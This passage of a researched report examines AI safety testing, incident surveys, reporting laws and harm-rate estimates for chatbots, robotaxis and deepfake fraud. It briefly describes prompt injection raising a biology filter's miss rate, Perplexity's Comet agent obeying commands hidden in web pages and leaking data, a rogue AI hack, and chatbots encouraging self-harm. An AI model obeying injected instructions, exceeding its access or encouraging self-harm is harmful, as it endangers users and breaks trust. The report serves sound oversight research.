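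OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its findings independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an organisation to delay publication.

Both arrangements came after the AI Safety Index had collected its evidence, and they address part of its criticism about independent review. An assessor with inside access can find out about a test that the company never published, or check whether a model card describes a test accurately. But a delayed report may arrive after businesses have chosen the model, and an assessor may miss problems outside the agreed scope. The assessors' reports also may not contain scores that customers can compare with those of Google's or Meta's models.

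### Why a deployer still has to test

Even a thorough, public test of a model can miss faults in a product built on it. The deployer chooses the model's instructions, data and tools, and changing any of these can change what the product does. xAI tested Grok 4.1 with the standing instructions from its own consumer product, but a business that builds on a model normally writes its own instructions.

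Test results can vary widely with the conditions of the test. xAI's filter for dangerous biology questions missed 3 per cent of direct requests, but 20 per cent of requests that included a prompt injection, which is text designed to override a system's instructions.

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with a built-in AI agent that can access other services, such as a user's email. In 2025, security researchers found that Comet could carry out commands hidden in a malicious web page, and that attackers could use specially written web addresses to extract data from connected services. Testing the same model without access to those services would not show what an attacker could take from a user's email account. Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of Comet as an agent.

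Responsibility is harder to assign when a business customises an agent. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, lets customers build agents from templates that run on OpenAI's models. HubSpot can't anticipate every use, and its customers can't inspect the underlying model. By default, an agent needs approval for its actions, but customers can let it run automatically in the background.

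How closely a company supervises an AI agent can matter more than the model's test score. Suppose a test finds that a model takes a wrong action in one step out of 1,000. If a company lets an agent take 200 steps before anyone checks its work, and the errors are independent, about 18 per cent of its runs will contain at least one wrong action. If an employee approves every step, they may catch most of those errors before they do harm. The developer can measure the error rate, but only the deployer knows how many steps the agent will take and who will be watching.

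OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures in the company's alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

### The argument over standard scores

Deployers would still benefit from comparable safety scores when choosing a model. A shop that wants a chatbot can compare several models' programming scores in minutes, but it can't easily find out which model is hardest to trick into revealing a customer's address. Common benchmarks also let outsiders repeat a test, catch mistakes such as xAI's English-only results, and see whether models are becoming safer.

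However, some properties depend so much on context that a single score would mislead. Stanford HAI notes that a fairness measure suited to a hiring tool may not suit medical diagnosis. An employer might want software to select men and women at similar rates, but a breast cancer test that flagged men as often as women would be inaccurate. Published scores can also overstate a model's ability if the test questions were in its training data, and none of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index adequately disclosed how much their test questions and training data overlapped.

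Context does matter when measuring fairness, but this explains few of the missing scores. Only one of Stanford HAI's nine responsible-AI benchmarks, BBQ, measures fairness and bias, so BBQ accounts for at most seven of the 55 cells that remain empty after the correction for Grok 4.1. Stanford HAI considers resistance to jailbreaks and refusal of harmful requests easier to measure consistently across models, yet developers differ widely in whether and how they report them. More plausible explanations for those gaps are that developers use other tests and have commercial reasons to keep bad results private.

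## What companies know and must report about their own incidents

A company may know about an AI failure that no newspaper has covered, so companies' own counts are a useful check on the public archives. In the joint McKinsey and Stanford HAI survey, the share of organisations reporting at least one incident was 8 per cent in both 2024 and 2025. The AIID's total rose by 55 per cent between those years.

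The two results are compatible. If twice as many companies use AI and each is as likely as before to have an incident, the number of incidents doubles, but the share of AI-using companies that have one stays the same. The survey provides little evidence that AI became more harmful within the typical company.

### How many incidents the 8 per cent had

The survey's two sponsors describe its results differently. McKinsey calls the frequency of incidents stable, while Stanford HAI writes that organisations reported an increase. The increase appears only among organisations that had at least one incident:

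| Incidents in the past year | Value used for the average | Share in 2024 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1.5 | 42% | 29% |
| 3–5 | 4 | 30% | 50% |
| 6–9 | 7.5 | 13% | 13% |
| 10 or more | 10 | 11% | 8% |
| Unknown | Left out | 5% | 0% |

The share with three to five incidents rose sharply, but the share with ten or more fell, as did the share with one or two. Using the middle of each band gives a rough average per affected organisation:

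2024: (0.42 × 1.5 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.13 × 7.5 + 0.11 × 10) / 0.96 ≈ 4.1

2025: (0.29 × 1.5 + 0.50 × 4 + 0.13 × 7.5 + 0.08 × 10) / 1.00 ≈ 4.2

That is a rise of about 3 per cent, but even its direction is uncertain because 10 is the lowest possible value for the top band. If organisations in that band averaged 20 incidents, the overall average would have fallen from 5.2 to 5.0.

These averages also come from very few people. The first round had 759 respondents, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), and the second had about 500, so 8 per cent is about 61 people in one year and 40 in the next. Each published percentage must correspond to a whole number of respondents, and if McKinsey didn't weight the answers, only groups of 64 and 38 fit all the figures. In that case, 19 respondents in each year reported three to five incidents, and their share rose because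 the rest of the group shrank.

With groups this small, the change from 30 to 50 per cent would be about as large as the margin of error, even if both samples were random. The samples weren't random, and the mix of respondents may also have changed. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* describes the first round's respondents as leaders in legal, data, engineering, risk and finance roles, among others.

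Even so, the survey suggests that the public archives miss many incidents. Thirty-eight organisations with an average of 4.2 incidents each would have had about 160 in total, while the AIID recorded 362 worldwide in 2025. Its editors would probably reject some of the 160, but the survey covered only about 500 of the many organisations that use AI.

### How well companies think they respond

Organisations that had incidents became less satisfied with how they handled them. The share rating their response "excellent" fell from 28 to 18 per cent, and "good" from 39 to 24 per cent. "Satisfactory" rose from 19 to 32 per cent, and "needs improvement" from 13 to 21 per cent.

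The number of people giving an "excellent" rating fell from about 18 to seven, which could easily be chance. The combined share of "excellent" and "good" ratings fell from 67 to 42 per cent, which is harder to dismiss. McKinsey concludes that companies' ability to respond isn't keeping up with more complex systems. Companies may instead expect more of themselves now. A company that has just written its first incident plan can see which steps it missed, whereas a year earlier it may have thought that switching the system off was an excellent response.

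### Why other surveys find incidents almost everywhere

Other surveys of large companies produced very different results. Infosys Knowledge Institute's *Responsible enterprise AI in the agentic era* (2025), from the research arm of an IT services company, reports that 95 per cent of the executives surveyed had seen at least one type of AI incident at their company. Insurance Journal reported that the accounting and consulting firm EY found that 99 per cent of the companies it surveyed had lost money because of AI-related risks. In a third survey, which Stanford researchers ran with the consultancy Accenture, each of five types of incident was reported by about half of the organisations.

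| Survey | Organisations | Who answered | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey and Stanford HAI, December 2025 to January 2026 | About 500, some with revenue under $1 billion | People responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk or investment | One year | 8% had an incident |
| Accenture and Stanford, January to February 2025 | 1,500 with revenue of at least $500 million | Not specified | Two years | 46% to 56% for each type |
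| Infosys, March to April 2025 | About 1,500 with revenue over $1 billion | Top executives and directors | Two years | 95% had an incident |
| EY, August to September 2025 | 975 respondents from companies with revenue over $1 billion | Top executives with some responsibility for AI | Not specified | 99% had losses |

The longer period explains little of the gap. If 8 per cent of companies have an incident each year, independently of the year before, about 15 per cent will have at least one over two years.

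The surveys' definitions matter more. The McKinsey survey used the OECD's definition, which requires actual harm. Infosys counts "lack of explainability" as an incident, meaning people can't tell why a system gives the results it does. A system can have this fault for years without hurting anyone. In EY's survey, 55 per cent of companies reported negative effects on their sustainability goals, which might mean only that their AI used more electricity than planned.

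Even under a stricter definition, the other surveys' figures would still be above 8 per cent. A third of Infosys's respondents reported privacy violations, as did 55 per cent of the organisations in the Accenture survey. Many of these would count as incidents under the OECD's definition, because they breach people's legal rights.

Respondents also differ in how serious an event must be before they mention it. An executive who sees "inaccurate or harmful predictions" on a list may tick it because a sales forecast was wrong. If asked only whether the company has had an "AI incident", the same executive might think of a case that was referred to lawyers. Infosys's results on damage suggest that its respondents didn't apply a consistent threshold. Of those who rated the damage, 39 per cent called it "severe" or "extremely severe", which Infosys defines as threatening the company's existence.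 Yet the average loss was about $800,000 over two years, at companies that each earn more than $1 billion a year. The loss figure leaves out fines and damage to reputation, but it is hard to believe that so many of these companies were in danger.

The EY and Infosys surveys also differ on losses. In EY's survey, 64 per cent of companies had lost more than $1 million, compared with 26 per cent in Infosys's, although both surveys covered companies of similar size in the same year.

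Large companies would report more incidents even if their AI were no more dangerous, because they run more of it. Suppose every AI project has a 1 per cent chance of causing an incident. A company with five projects then has about a 5 per cent chance of at least one incident, while a company with 100 has a 63 per cent chance. The companies in Infosys's data had worked on roughly 100 projects over two years, with averages from 75 to 115 depending on the size of their responsible-AI team.

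A respondent's job can bias the answer in either direction. A chief executive may hear about a loss without knowing whether AI caused it, and may never hear about smaller failures. When EY asked the executives it surveyed to choose the right controls for five AI risks, only 12 per cent on average answered correctly. McKinsey's respondents probably worked more closely with the systems, but many would have had to admit to failures in their own work to report them. Infosys and EY also sell services that help companies manage AI.

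AI therefore probably causes real harm at well over 8 per cent of large companies in a given year, but the figures of 95 and 99 per cent include many cases that would not qualify for any incident archive.

### Companies that don't look for incidents

A company that keeps no records of what its AI does can truthfully report that it knows of no incidents. Suppose an online grocer's chatbot wrongly tells 40 customers a year that a product contains no nuts, and each of them has an allergic reaction. The grocer doesn't store the conversations, so it learns only about the one customer who complains. It then starts logging conversations and checking the answers, which prevents half of the errors and finds half of the rest. The grocer now harms 20 customers a year instead of 40, but the number of incidents it knows about rises from one to ten.

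Infosys found that companies with better responsible-AI practices tended to report five or more types of incident, while companies with weaker practices reported three or fewer. The companies with the best practices reported fewer types, but there were only 25 of them. Infosys suggests that larger teams detect and track more problems, and that companies improve their practices after something has gone wrong.

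Companies with more than 25 people working on responsible AI also had total losses 16 per cent higher than those with smaller teams. But they ran at least 24 per cent more projects, so their average loss per project was lower. The higher total is therefore not evidence that hiring safety staff makes AI more dangerous.

Many companies still have large gaps in what they know about their employees' use of AI. Two thirds of those in EY's survey let employees build or deploy their own AI agents in some form, and half said they lacked a high level of visibility into how employees use agents. If a salesperson's agent sends a customer's file to the wrong address, the person who fills in the survey may never find out.

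### What the law requires companies to report

Companies rarely volunteer what they do find out, as the study of US company filings showed. Four legal duties in the European Union, California and New York now require some companies to tell the authorities:

| Law | Who reports | What counts | To whom | By when | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code of practice | No duty to publish |
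| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National authorities | Within 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for the disruption of critical infrastructure | No duty to publish |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful ("frontier") models | Catastrophic harm and certain security breaches, losses of control and acts of deception by a model | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | Only an anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
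| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and losses of control | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours | No duty to publish individual reports |

A "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act involves a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Mengesha and colleagues argue that this definition leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious.

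Two of the four duties were clearly in force by the start of December 2026. Article 55 has applied since August 2025 and SB 53 since January 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Article 73 was originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Even on the original timetable, companies would have been reporting under Article 73 for only four months by now.

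Illinois has become the third state with a frontier-AI law that covers incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. In November, the Governor of California announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight in that state (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

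China has had a related duty since 2023. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026), providers of generative AI there must give users a way to report problems and must tell the government about illegal content. A banned political text would have to be reported even if it had harmed nobody, so the reports would not measure incidents as the OECD defines them.

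### Why the new duties add little to public counts

Most incidents in the public archives fall outside these laws. People who use AI for scams won't report themselves to the AI Office. The law firm that filed a court motion with AI-generated errors wouldn't have to report them under any of the four duties, because the firm isn't a frontier developer and ordinary legal drafting isn't a high-risk use under the AI Act.

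Even serious failures by leading developers can fall outside the rules. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't apply to a hack involving OpenAI. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. SB 53's definition of a reportable incident includes a developer's loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a model could break into another company's computers without meeting that part of the definition.

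Even when a company must report an incident, the report usually stays with the authority that receives it. For example, software that decides which emergency patients doctors see first is a high-risk system under the AI Act. If it ranked a patient too low and the patient died, Article 73 would give the provider at most ten days to tell the national authority. The case would still reach the AIID and AIM only if someone, such as a journalist or the patient's family, made it public. Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports under Articles 55 and 73 go to different parts of the EU system, and that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them.

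A reporting duty also works only if companies notice their incidents. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale, but it doesn't specify a method of analysis. Two providers of the same kind of product could report very different numbers of incidents if one reads customer complaints and the other tests a sample of decisions every week.

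### What designers of reporting systems propose

*Explainer for “An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting”*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends a US system with three reporting channels. Companies would have to report certain incidents, individuals and organisations could report others voluntarily, and members of the public would have an easy way to report harm. All three channels would use the same classification. An independent agency would investigate major incidents and recommend how to prevent them, much as safety boards do after transport accidents.

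CSET based the proposal on the weaknesses of simpler reporting systems. Voluntary reporting in US healthcare missed incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare. A mandatory system for companies would miss harms that only the victims know about, such as a landlord's software wrongly rejecting a tenant.

Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power, medicine and pesticides. Pesticide reports come from farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and many others, because no single group sees all the harm. Wei and Heim expect the same to be true of AI, and note that some developers still lack a way for users to report harm.

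They also warn against using one system both to help companies learn from failures and to hold them responsible, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. An engineer who has found a dangerous fault is less likely to report it voluntarily if the recipient can fine her employer. Regulators may also avoid asking for reports that would make their own work look bad. CSET's three channels could avoid this conflict if different bodies ran them.

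Aviation offers a model for learning from incidents. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates US airlines, but NASA runs the confidential system that pilots and others can use to report safety problems. NASA has no power over airlines, can guarantee anonymity and can offer some protection from legal liability. Wei and Heim call this system the "gold standard" for voluntary reporting to a body that isn't a regulator.

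A confidential reporting system like this would help safety more than it would help the public count of incidents. A nurse could report that transcription software had changed a drug dose, and other hospitals could then check their own copies of the software. But to protect the nurse, the system's operator might have to remove the date, the hospital's name and the patient's injury, which are among the details an AI Incident Database (AIID) editor needs to create an entry.

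## Whether more use explains the rise

Growth in AI use could account for the whole rise in recorded incidents between 2024 and 2025. The AIID's count rose by 55 per cent, while most measures of AI use rose by far more. If only use had changed, the count should have grown faster than it did. But nobody measures the use of AI as a whole, and the available substitutes give growth rates from under 60 to nearly 500 per cent.

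### Why exposure is usually missing

The company running an AI system often knows how much people use it, but it seldom has to publish the figures. Robotaxi companies in the United States must report crashes to the federal government, but not how far their cars drove. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers founded, points out in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Outsiders therefore can't calculate a crash rate for Waymo's competitors.

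For many other uses of AI, nobody has a total count. State and local police run most facial recognition searches in US policing, for example, but no one keeps a complete record of how many.

Researchers therefore build estimates from partial sources. Mengesha and colleagues suggest estimating how many people are exposed to voice-clone fraud by combining a census with a survey. If a census counted 60 million people over 65 and a survey found that a tenth of that age group had received a voice-clone fraud call, about 6 million of them would have been exposed. An error in either source would cause an error in the harm rate.

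### How fast use has grown

The most familiar measure of AI use is the share of businesses that have adopted it. In Canada this share grew by more than half in the year to spring 2026.

Such shares understate growth in the volume of AI use because they count each business once. An insurer counts as one AI-using business when three employees try a chatbot, and still counts as one a year later when the chatbot answers every customer's question. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes anecdotal evidence that a company's usage changes sharply when it moves from a pilot to everyday operation. Business surveys also leave out consumers, who are involved in many of the incidents.

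Consumer use has grown faster. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and 850 million in December 2025, according to figures that Mengesha and colleagues collected. They also cite a December 2025 survey in which 32 per cent of US adults had used a chatbot for health information, double the share a year earlier.

Spending and message counts come closer to measuring volume. Trout and colleagues report that business spending on the most advanced models more than quadrupled in 2025, and that daily messages to ChatGPT rose 5.8-fold between 2024 and 2025.

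The choice among these measures changes what the incident count implies. Dividing the 1.55-fold rise by the growth in use gives the combined change in the harm rate and the recording probability:

| Measure of use | Growth | Implied change in harm rate × recording probability |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Canadian businesses using AI, spring 2025 to spring 2026 | 1.57-fold | To 0.98 of its former level |
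| ChatGPT's weekly users, average for 2024 to average for 2025 | 2.7-fold | To 0.57 |
| Business spending on advanced models, during 2025 | More than 4-fold | To less than 0.39 |
| Daily messages to ChatGPT, 2024 to 2025 | 5.8-fold | To 0.27 |

The averages in the second row are calculated assuming steady growth between the published figures. None of the four measures suits the whole archive, which also covers facial recognition, driving software and fraud.

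On each of them, though, more use is enough to explain the rise. They differ in how much some other factor must have held the count down. That factor could equally have been safer AI or a fall in the share of harmful events that reached the archive. Telling the two apart requires an estimate of harm from outside the archive, which is possible for only one kind of harm at a time.

### Turning a count into a trajectory

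Mengesha and colleagues have developed a method for doing this. It starts with a precisely defined question in four parts, called SORT: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe. "Are chatbots becoming more dangerous?" can't be answered with data. A usable version is "Of all the conversations each year in which a US user seeks support about self-harm, in how many does a chatbot encourage it or fail to discourage it?"

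The researcher then estimates harm and exposure for two periods, using the best of four tiers of evidence:

1. An authoritative source measures the quantity directly, as official crash reports do.
2. The researcher combines several partial sources.
3. Experts give a plausible range.
4. The researcher abstains, because the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

The result is no more reliable than the weaker of the two estimates. In this method, incident databases supply only a minimum for harm, because the true number of events can't be lower than the number recorded.

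Dividing harm by exposure gives the harm rate for each period. The two trends together place the question in one of four trajectories:

| | Harm rate falling | Harm rate rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falling | Receding | Concentrating |

If the evidence can't establish either trend, the question is labeled "unclassifiable". The labels describe only direction. Total harm can still grow under "mitigating" if exposure rises faster than the harm rate falls.

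### Chatbot conversations about self-harm

The most detailed worked example is the self-harm case. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that exposure tripled to about 12 million conversations in 2025, while harmful conversations rose by two thirds to about 4 million. They built both estimates from partial sources because no source counts either quantity.

The estimate starts with the roughly 18 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users who live in the United States. It then scales this number up to cover other chatbots, using ChatGPT's share of web traffic to such services. This gives 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 per cent of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that rate to 243 million people gives about 365,000 such conversations a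 week.

They based the harm rate on OpenAI's tests of how often its models gave an "undesired" response in such conversations. They assumed 60 per cent until July 2025, while GPT-4o was typically the default model, 20 per cent in August and September, after the release of GPT-5, and 8 per cent from October, after an update.

The whole fall in the harm rate therefore happened in the last five months of 2025. Until then the assumed rate is constant, so all the growth in harm comes from more use. A month-by-month calculation from the inputs gives about 130,000 harmful conversations in January 2024, about 600,000 in July 2025 and about 130,000 again in December 2025. The yearly totals of 2.4 million and 4 million don't show this rise and fall. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a reversal within a period.

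By contrast, individual cases tripled in both incident archives, the AIID and AIM, even after duplicates, composite stories and safety tests were removed. When software estimated the harm behind each AIID entry, the total rose from two cases in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, because two composite entries described large numbers of users or chatbots. Anyone relying on these counts would conclude that chatbots had become several times more dangerous.

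Most of the individual cases in the archives involve a death or injury, while the estimates count bad responses. Many of the reported suicides followed thousands of messages, and models can behave worse as a conversation gets longer. Deaths could rise even while the average response improved, if the longest conversations with the most vulnerable people went badly.

#### Whether OpenAI's figures hold for other chatbots

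The estimate assumes that users of every chatbot raise the subject as often as ChatGPT users do, and that every chatbot responds equally well. This is doubtful for "companion" services such as Character.AI, which are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users. The estimate depended more on this assumption in 2025 than in 2024, because ChatGPT's share of chatbot use was shrinking.

The overall harm rate would still have fallen, from 60 to 42 per cent, if a third of the 2025 conversations took place on other services and those services made no progress from a 60 per cent failure rate. The number of harmful conversations would be about 5 million instead of 4 million. Even if every conversation on those services had gone wrong, the overall rate would have been about 56 per cent.

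The conclusion could be reversed if companion services had a much larger share of conversations about suicide than web traffic suggests. For example, half of all such conversations would have to take place outside ChatGPT, and about 87 per cent of that half would have to go wrong.

OpenAI's measurements of its own models are a more serious weakness. The company tested responses to "challenging" conversations, which were probably harder than average, so the estimate of millions of harmful conversations is probably too high. If only a tenth of conversations were that difficult and the rest went well, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000 harmful conversations. The harm rate would still have fallen by the same proportion. But if GPT-5 improved mainly on the kind of conversation tested, the real fall was smaller. Some users also chose older models, and there were no figures for the models before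 GPT-4o.

#### What the 58.6 per cent means

Mengesha and colleagues give the "mitigating" verdict a weight of 58.6 per cent, against 9.8 per cent for "escalating" and 31.6 per cent for "unclassifiable". To get these weights, they allowed each harm estimate to be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They gave the true number of harmful conversations in 2025, for instance, a 95 per cent chance of lying between 2 million and 8 million. They then drew random values from these ranges many times and recorded which trajectory each combination produced.

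The 58.6 per cent is not the probability that the harm rate fell. In a recalculation from the same inputs, the harm rate falls by more than about 5 per cent in roughly 82 per cent of draws and rises by more than that in roughly 14 per cent. To be cautious when the evidence points both ways, the method subtracts the second share from the first. This leaves a little under 70 per cent to divide between "mitigating" and "escalating", and the rest goes to "unclassifiable".

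The researchers also drew harm and exposure independently, although they calculated harm from exposure. If they overestimated the number of chatbot users by half, both totals would be too high by the same factor and the harm rate wouldn't change. The conclusion depends much more on OpenAI's response rates than on the estimated number of users.

### Indices for all of generative AI

Trout and colleagues made a broader comparison, covering generative AI as a whole from 2023 to 2025. They combined several data series into an index of incidents and several others into an index of use, setting each series to 1 in its first year where the data allowed:

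| Incident index | Usage index |
|---|---|
| AIID incidents involving generative AI | Monthly users of Google's Gemini |
| OpenAI's disclosures: complaints under EU law, content it acted against, and reports to a US child-protection centre | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
| Anthropic's disclosures: accounts it banned, and reports to the same centre | Daily messages to ChatGPT |
| Lawsuits over generative AI, mostly in the US | Tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) |
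| | Business spending on access to models, counted twice |

By 2025 the incident index stood at 3.77 and the usage index at 19.26. Each year, incidents had roughly doubled and use had more than quadrupled. Incidents per unit of use had therefore fallen by about 80 per cent in two years.

To test this result, they recalculated the ratio without each series, and then without each pair of series. The ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception left out both the AIID and the lawsuits, which left only company disclosures, and these had almost no data for 2023. With one series removed, the ratio for 2025 ranged from 11 to 31 per cent of its 2023 level.

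These tests show that no single series produced the result, but they can't correct a bias that most of the series share. The usage index may exaggerate growth in the opportunity for harm, because newer models use many more tokens to reason through the same question and Google's total includes the AI summaries it adds to ordinary searches. The fall is much smaller when OpenAI's disclosures are compared with messages to ChatGPT, which match more closely. Between 2024 and 2025, the disclosures grew 5.1-fold and the messages 5.8-fold, so disclosures per message fell by only about 12 per cent.

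Even that comparison is hard to interpret, because a company that spends more on detecting misuse will find more of it. Banning an account may prevent harm, yet it raises the incident index. Trout and colleagues argue that this makes their result conservative. But they also suspect that the AIID misses a growing share of incidents as AI becomes routine, which would make the fall look larger than it was. They call the finding directional rather than definitive, and say three yearly data points are too few to establish a trend.

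Incidents may also be getting more severe. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy in 2022, while the lawsuits of 2025 included wrongful death claims. If incidents per unit of use fell by 80 per cent but the average loss per incident grew tenfold, each unit of use would cause twice as much loss as before.

The analysis comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which employs the corresponding author. Other authors work for insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI. An insurance business benefits from evidence that AI is reliable enough to insure and from evidence that its worst failures are growing, and the analysis presents both. Sean McGregor, who co-wrote the AIID's editorial guide, also co-wrote this analysis, the SORT method and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. The three works agree that raw counts exaggerate danger, but their teams are not independent.

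### Robotaxis, where the miles are known

Driverless cars allow a better test because crashes leave official records and at least one company publishes its mileage. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 reports of injury or property damage to the US road-safety regulator in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that driverless mileage rose over the same period from about 57 million to 187 million miles a year, so reports per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. They classify this as "mitigating", with a weight of 91 per cent.

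The mileage for 2025 is uncertain because the industry's own total stops in May. The researchers extended it using Waymo's announced milestones and two estimates of Waymo's share of all driverless miles, 49 and 68 per cent. The rate fell under both estimates, to about 4.4 crashes per million miles using only the lower share and about 7.5 using only the higher.

The calculation doesn't account for a bigger problem, which is a change in the reporting rules. Until an amendment took effect in 2025, a robotaxi that scraped its underside while turning into a car park had to be reported as a crash. IIHS judged that only 22 per cent of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 were serious enough for an ordinary driver to have told the police. If the true rate had stayed at 9.4, the new rules would have had to remove about 740 crashes from the 2025 total. That is a lot, but it is possible because so many of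 the earlier reports were minor. IIHS also had to delete hundreds of duplicate records, and such duplicates may inflate the totals for both years.

Crashes that set off an airbag are a better guide, since companies had to report them throughout. Waymo reported 34 such crashes in its cars' first 71.1 million driverless miles and about 66 in the 220.6 million miles they had driven by March 2026. The total almost doubled, but the 149.5 million miles in between had about 32 of these crashes, or 0.21 per million miles, down from 0.48 before. The rate for human drivers in the areas where Waymo operated was about 1.7 at both points, so a move to easier streets probably doesn't explain the improvement.

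#### Comparison with human drivers

Rates can also show whether a system is safer than what it replaces. IIHS found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The gap varied by city. Waymo had 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where there was little data.

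IIHS found an 81 per cent reduction in crashes that caused an injury. Carscoops, a motoring site, reported in *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) that Waymo had calculated a similar reduction of 82 per cent over 271 million miles to the end of June 2026, or 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The two analyses judged crashes differently, but both rely on Waymo's mileage.

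The comparison is limited because, as Quartz (2026) notes, the cars drive only on urban roads that have been mapped in advance. It also depends on which miles are counted. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. An empty robotaxi can still hit a pedestrian, so those miles belong in the crash rate. But if carrying someone one mile takes almost two miles of driving, an 82 per cent reduction per mile driven is a reduction of about 64 per cent per mile travelled with a passenger.

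#### What news-based counts miss

California's records also show how much of this an incident archive picks up. Companies testing driverless cars there must report every collision. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared these reports with the AIID's monthly count of driverless-car incidents from 2019 to early 2025. The AIID recorded zero to four incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 reports. The correlation was only 0.12, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for delays in news coverage barely raised the correlation.

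The researchers then divided the AIID's incidents by the miles companies had reported to the state. From December 2020 to November 2024, the raw count was flat, while the rate per mile drifted down. They conclude that the incidents are explained by more driving rather than by growing danger. The data are too sparse to support that firmly, since a decline this large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time even if the rate had not changed.

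### Harms with no usable denominator

Deliberate misuse is the hardest to assess, because attackers don't report their attempts and failed attempts usually leave no record. The study of company filings showed that it is also a large part of the problem. Mengesha and colleagues tried to classify two kinds of misuse but couldn't classify either.

It was unclear whether harm from AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms had risen or fallen. The telecommunications company Verizon's yearly report recorded 117 data breaches at large financial organisations in one year and 50 in the next. Breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300 over the same period, and in most cases Verizon didn't know the organisation's size. The apparent fall among large firms may reflect which investigators shared their data. No source records how many attacks failed or which ones used AI.

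Wrongful arrests after a facial recognition error can't be classified either, though nobody intends them. Civil liberties campaigners documented two cases a year in the United States from 2022 to 2024, all of which had reached the courts or the press. The last good survey of police use of the technology dates from 2020, when police in 20 per cent of cities used it. Projections from that figure range from 25 to 56 per cent for 2025.

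For deepfake investment scams, whether more use explains the rise depends on which denominator the researcher picks. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025, and losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but the FBI didn't report on AI separately before then, so there is no earlier figure to compare. Most victims never complain. If the total number of complaints is still a fair guide to the trend, harm rose about 1.5-fold.

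The harm rate per American online would also rise 1.5-fold, because the number of Americans online hardly changed. The rate per scam attempt could fall, because security companies report that deepfake attacks have increased several-fold. Mengesha and colleagues think attempts more likely than not grew faster than losses, but they call this a best guess and decline to classify the trend.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, however, suggests that growing use of the tools doesn't fully explain the rise in incidents for deepfakes in general. It estimated use from the number of programmers who had bookmarked eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, giving older bookmarks less weight. After adjusting for this and for public attention, it found that incidents jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of data. But bookmarks don't show how many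 fake videos each person made, and they don't capture fraudsters' use of commercial voice-cloning services.

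## Whether better reporting explains the rise

Increased use of AI is enough to explain the rise in recorded incidents, but better reporting may have contributed too. If AI became safer per use while journalists and editors recorded a larger share of the harm, the count could still have risen by 55 per cent. Nobody has measured that share, the recording probability p, for AI as a whole in any year.

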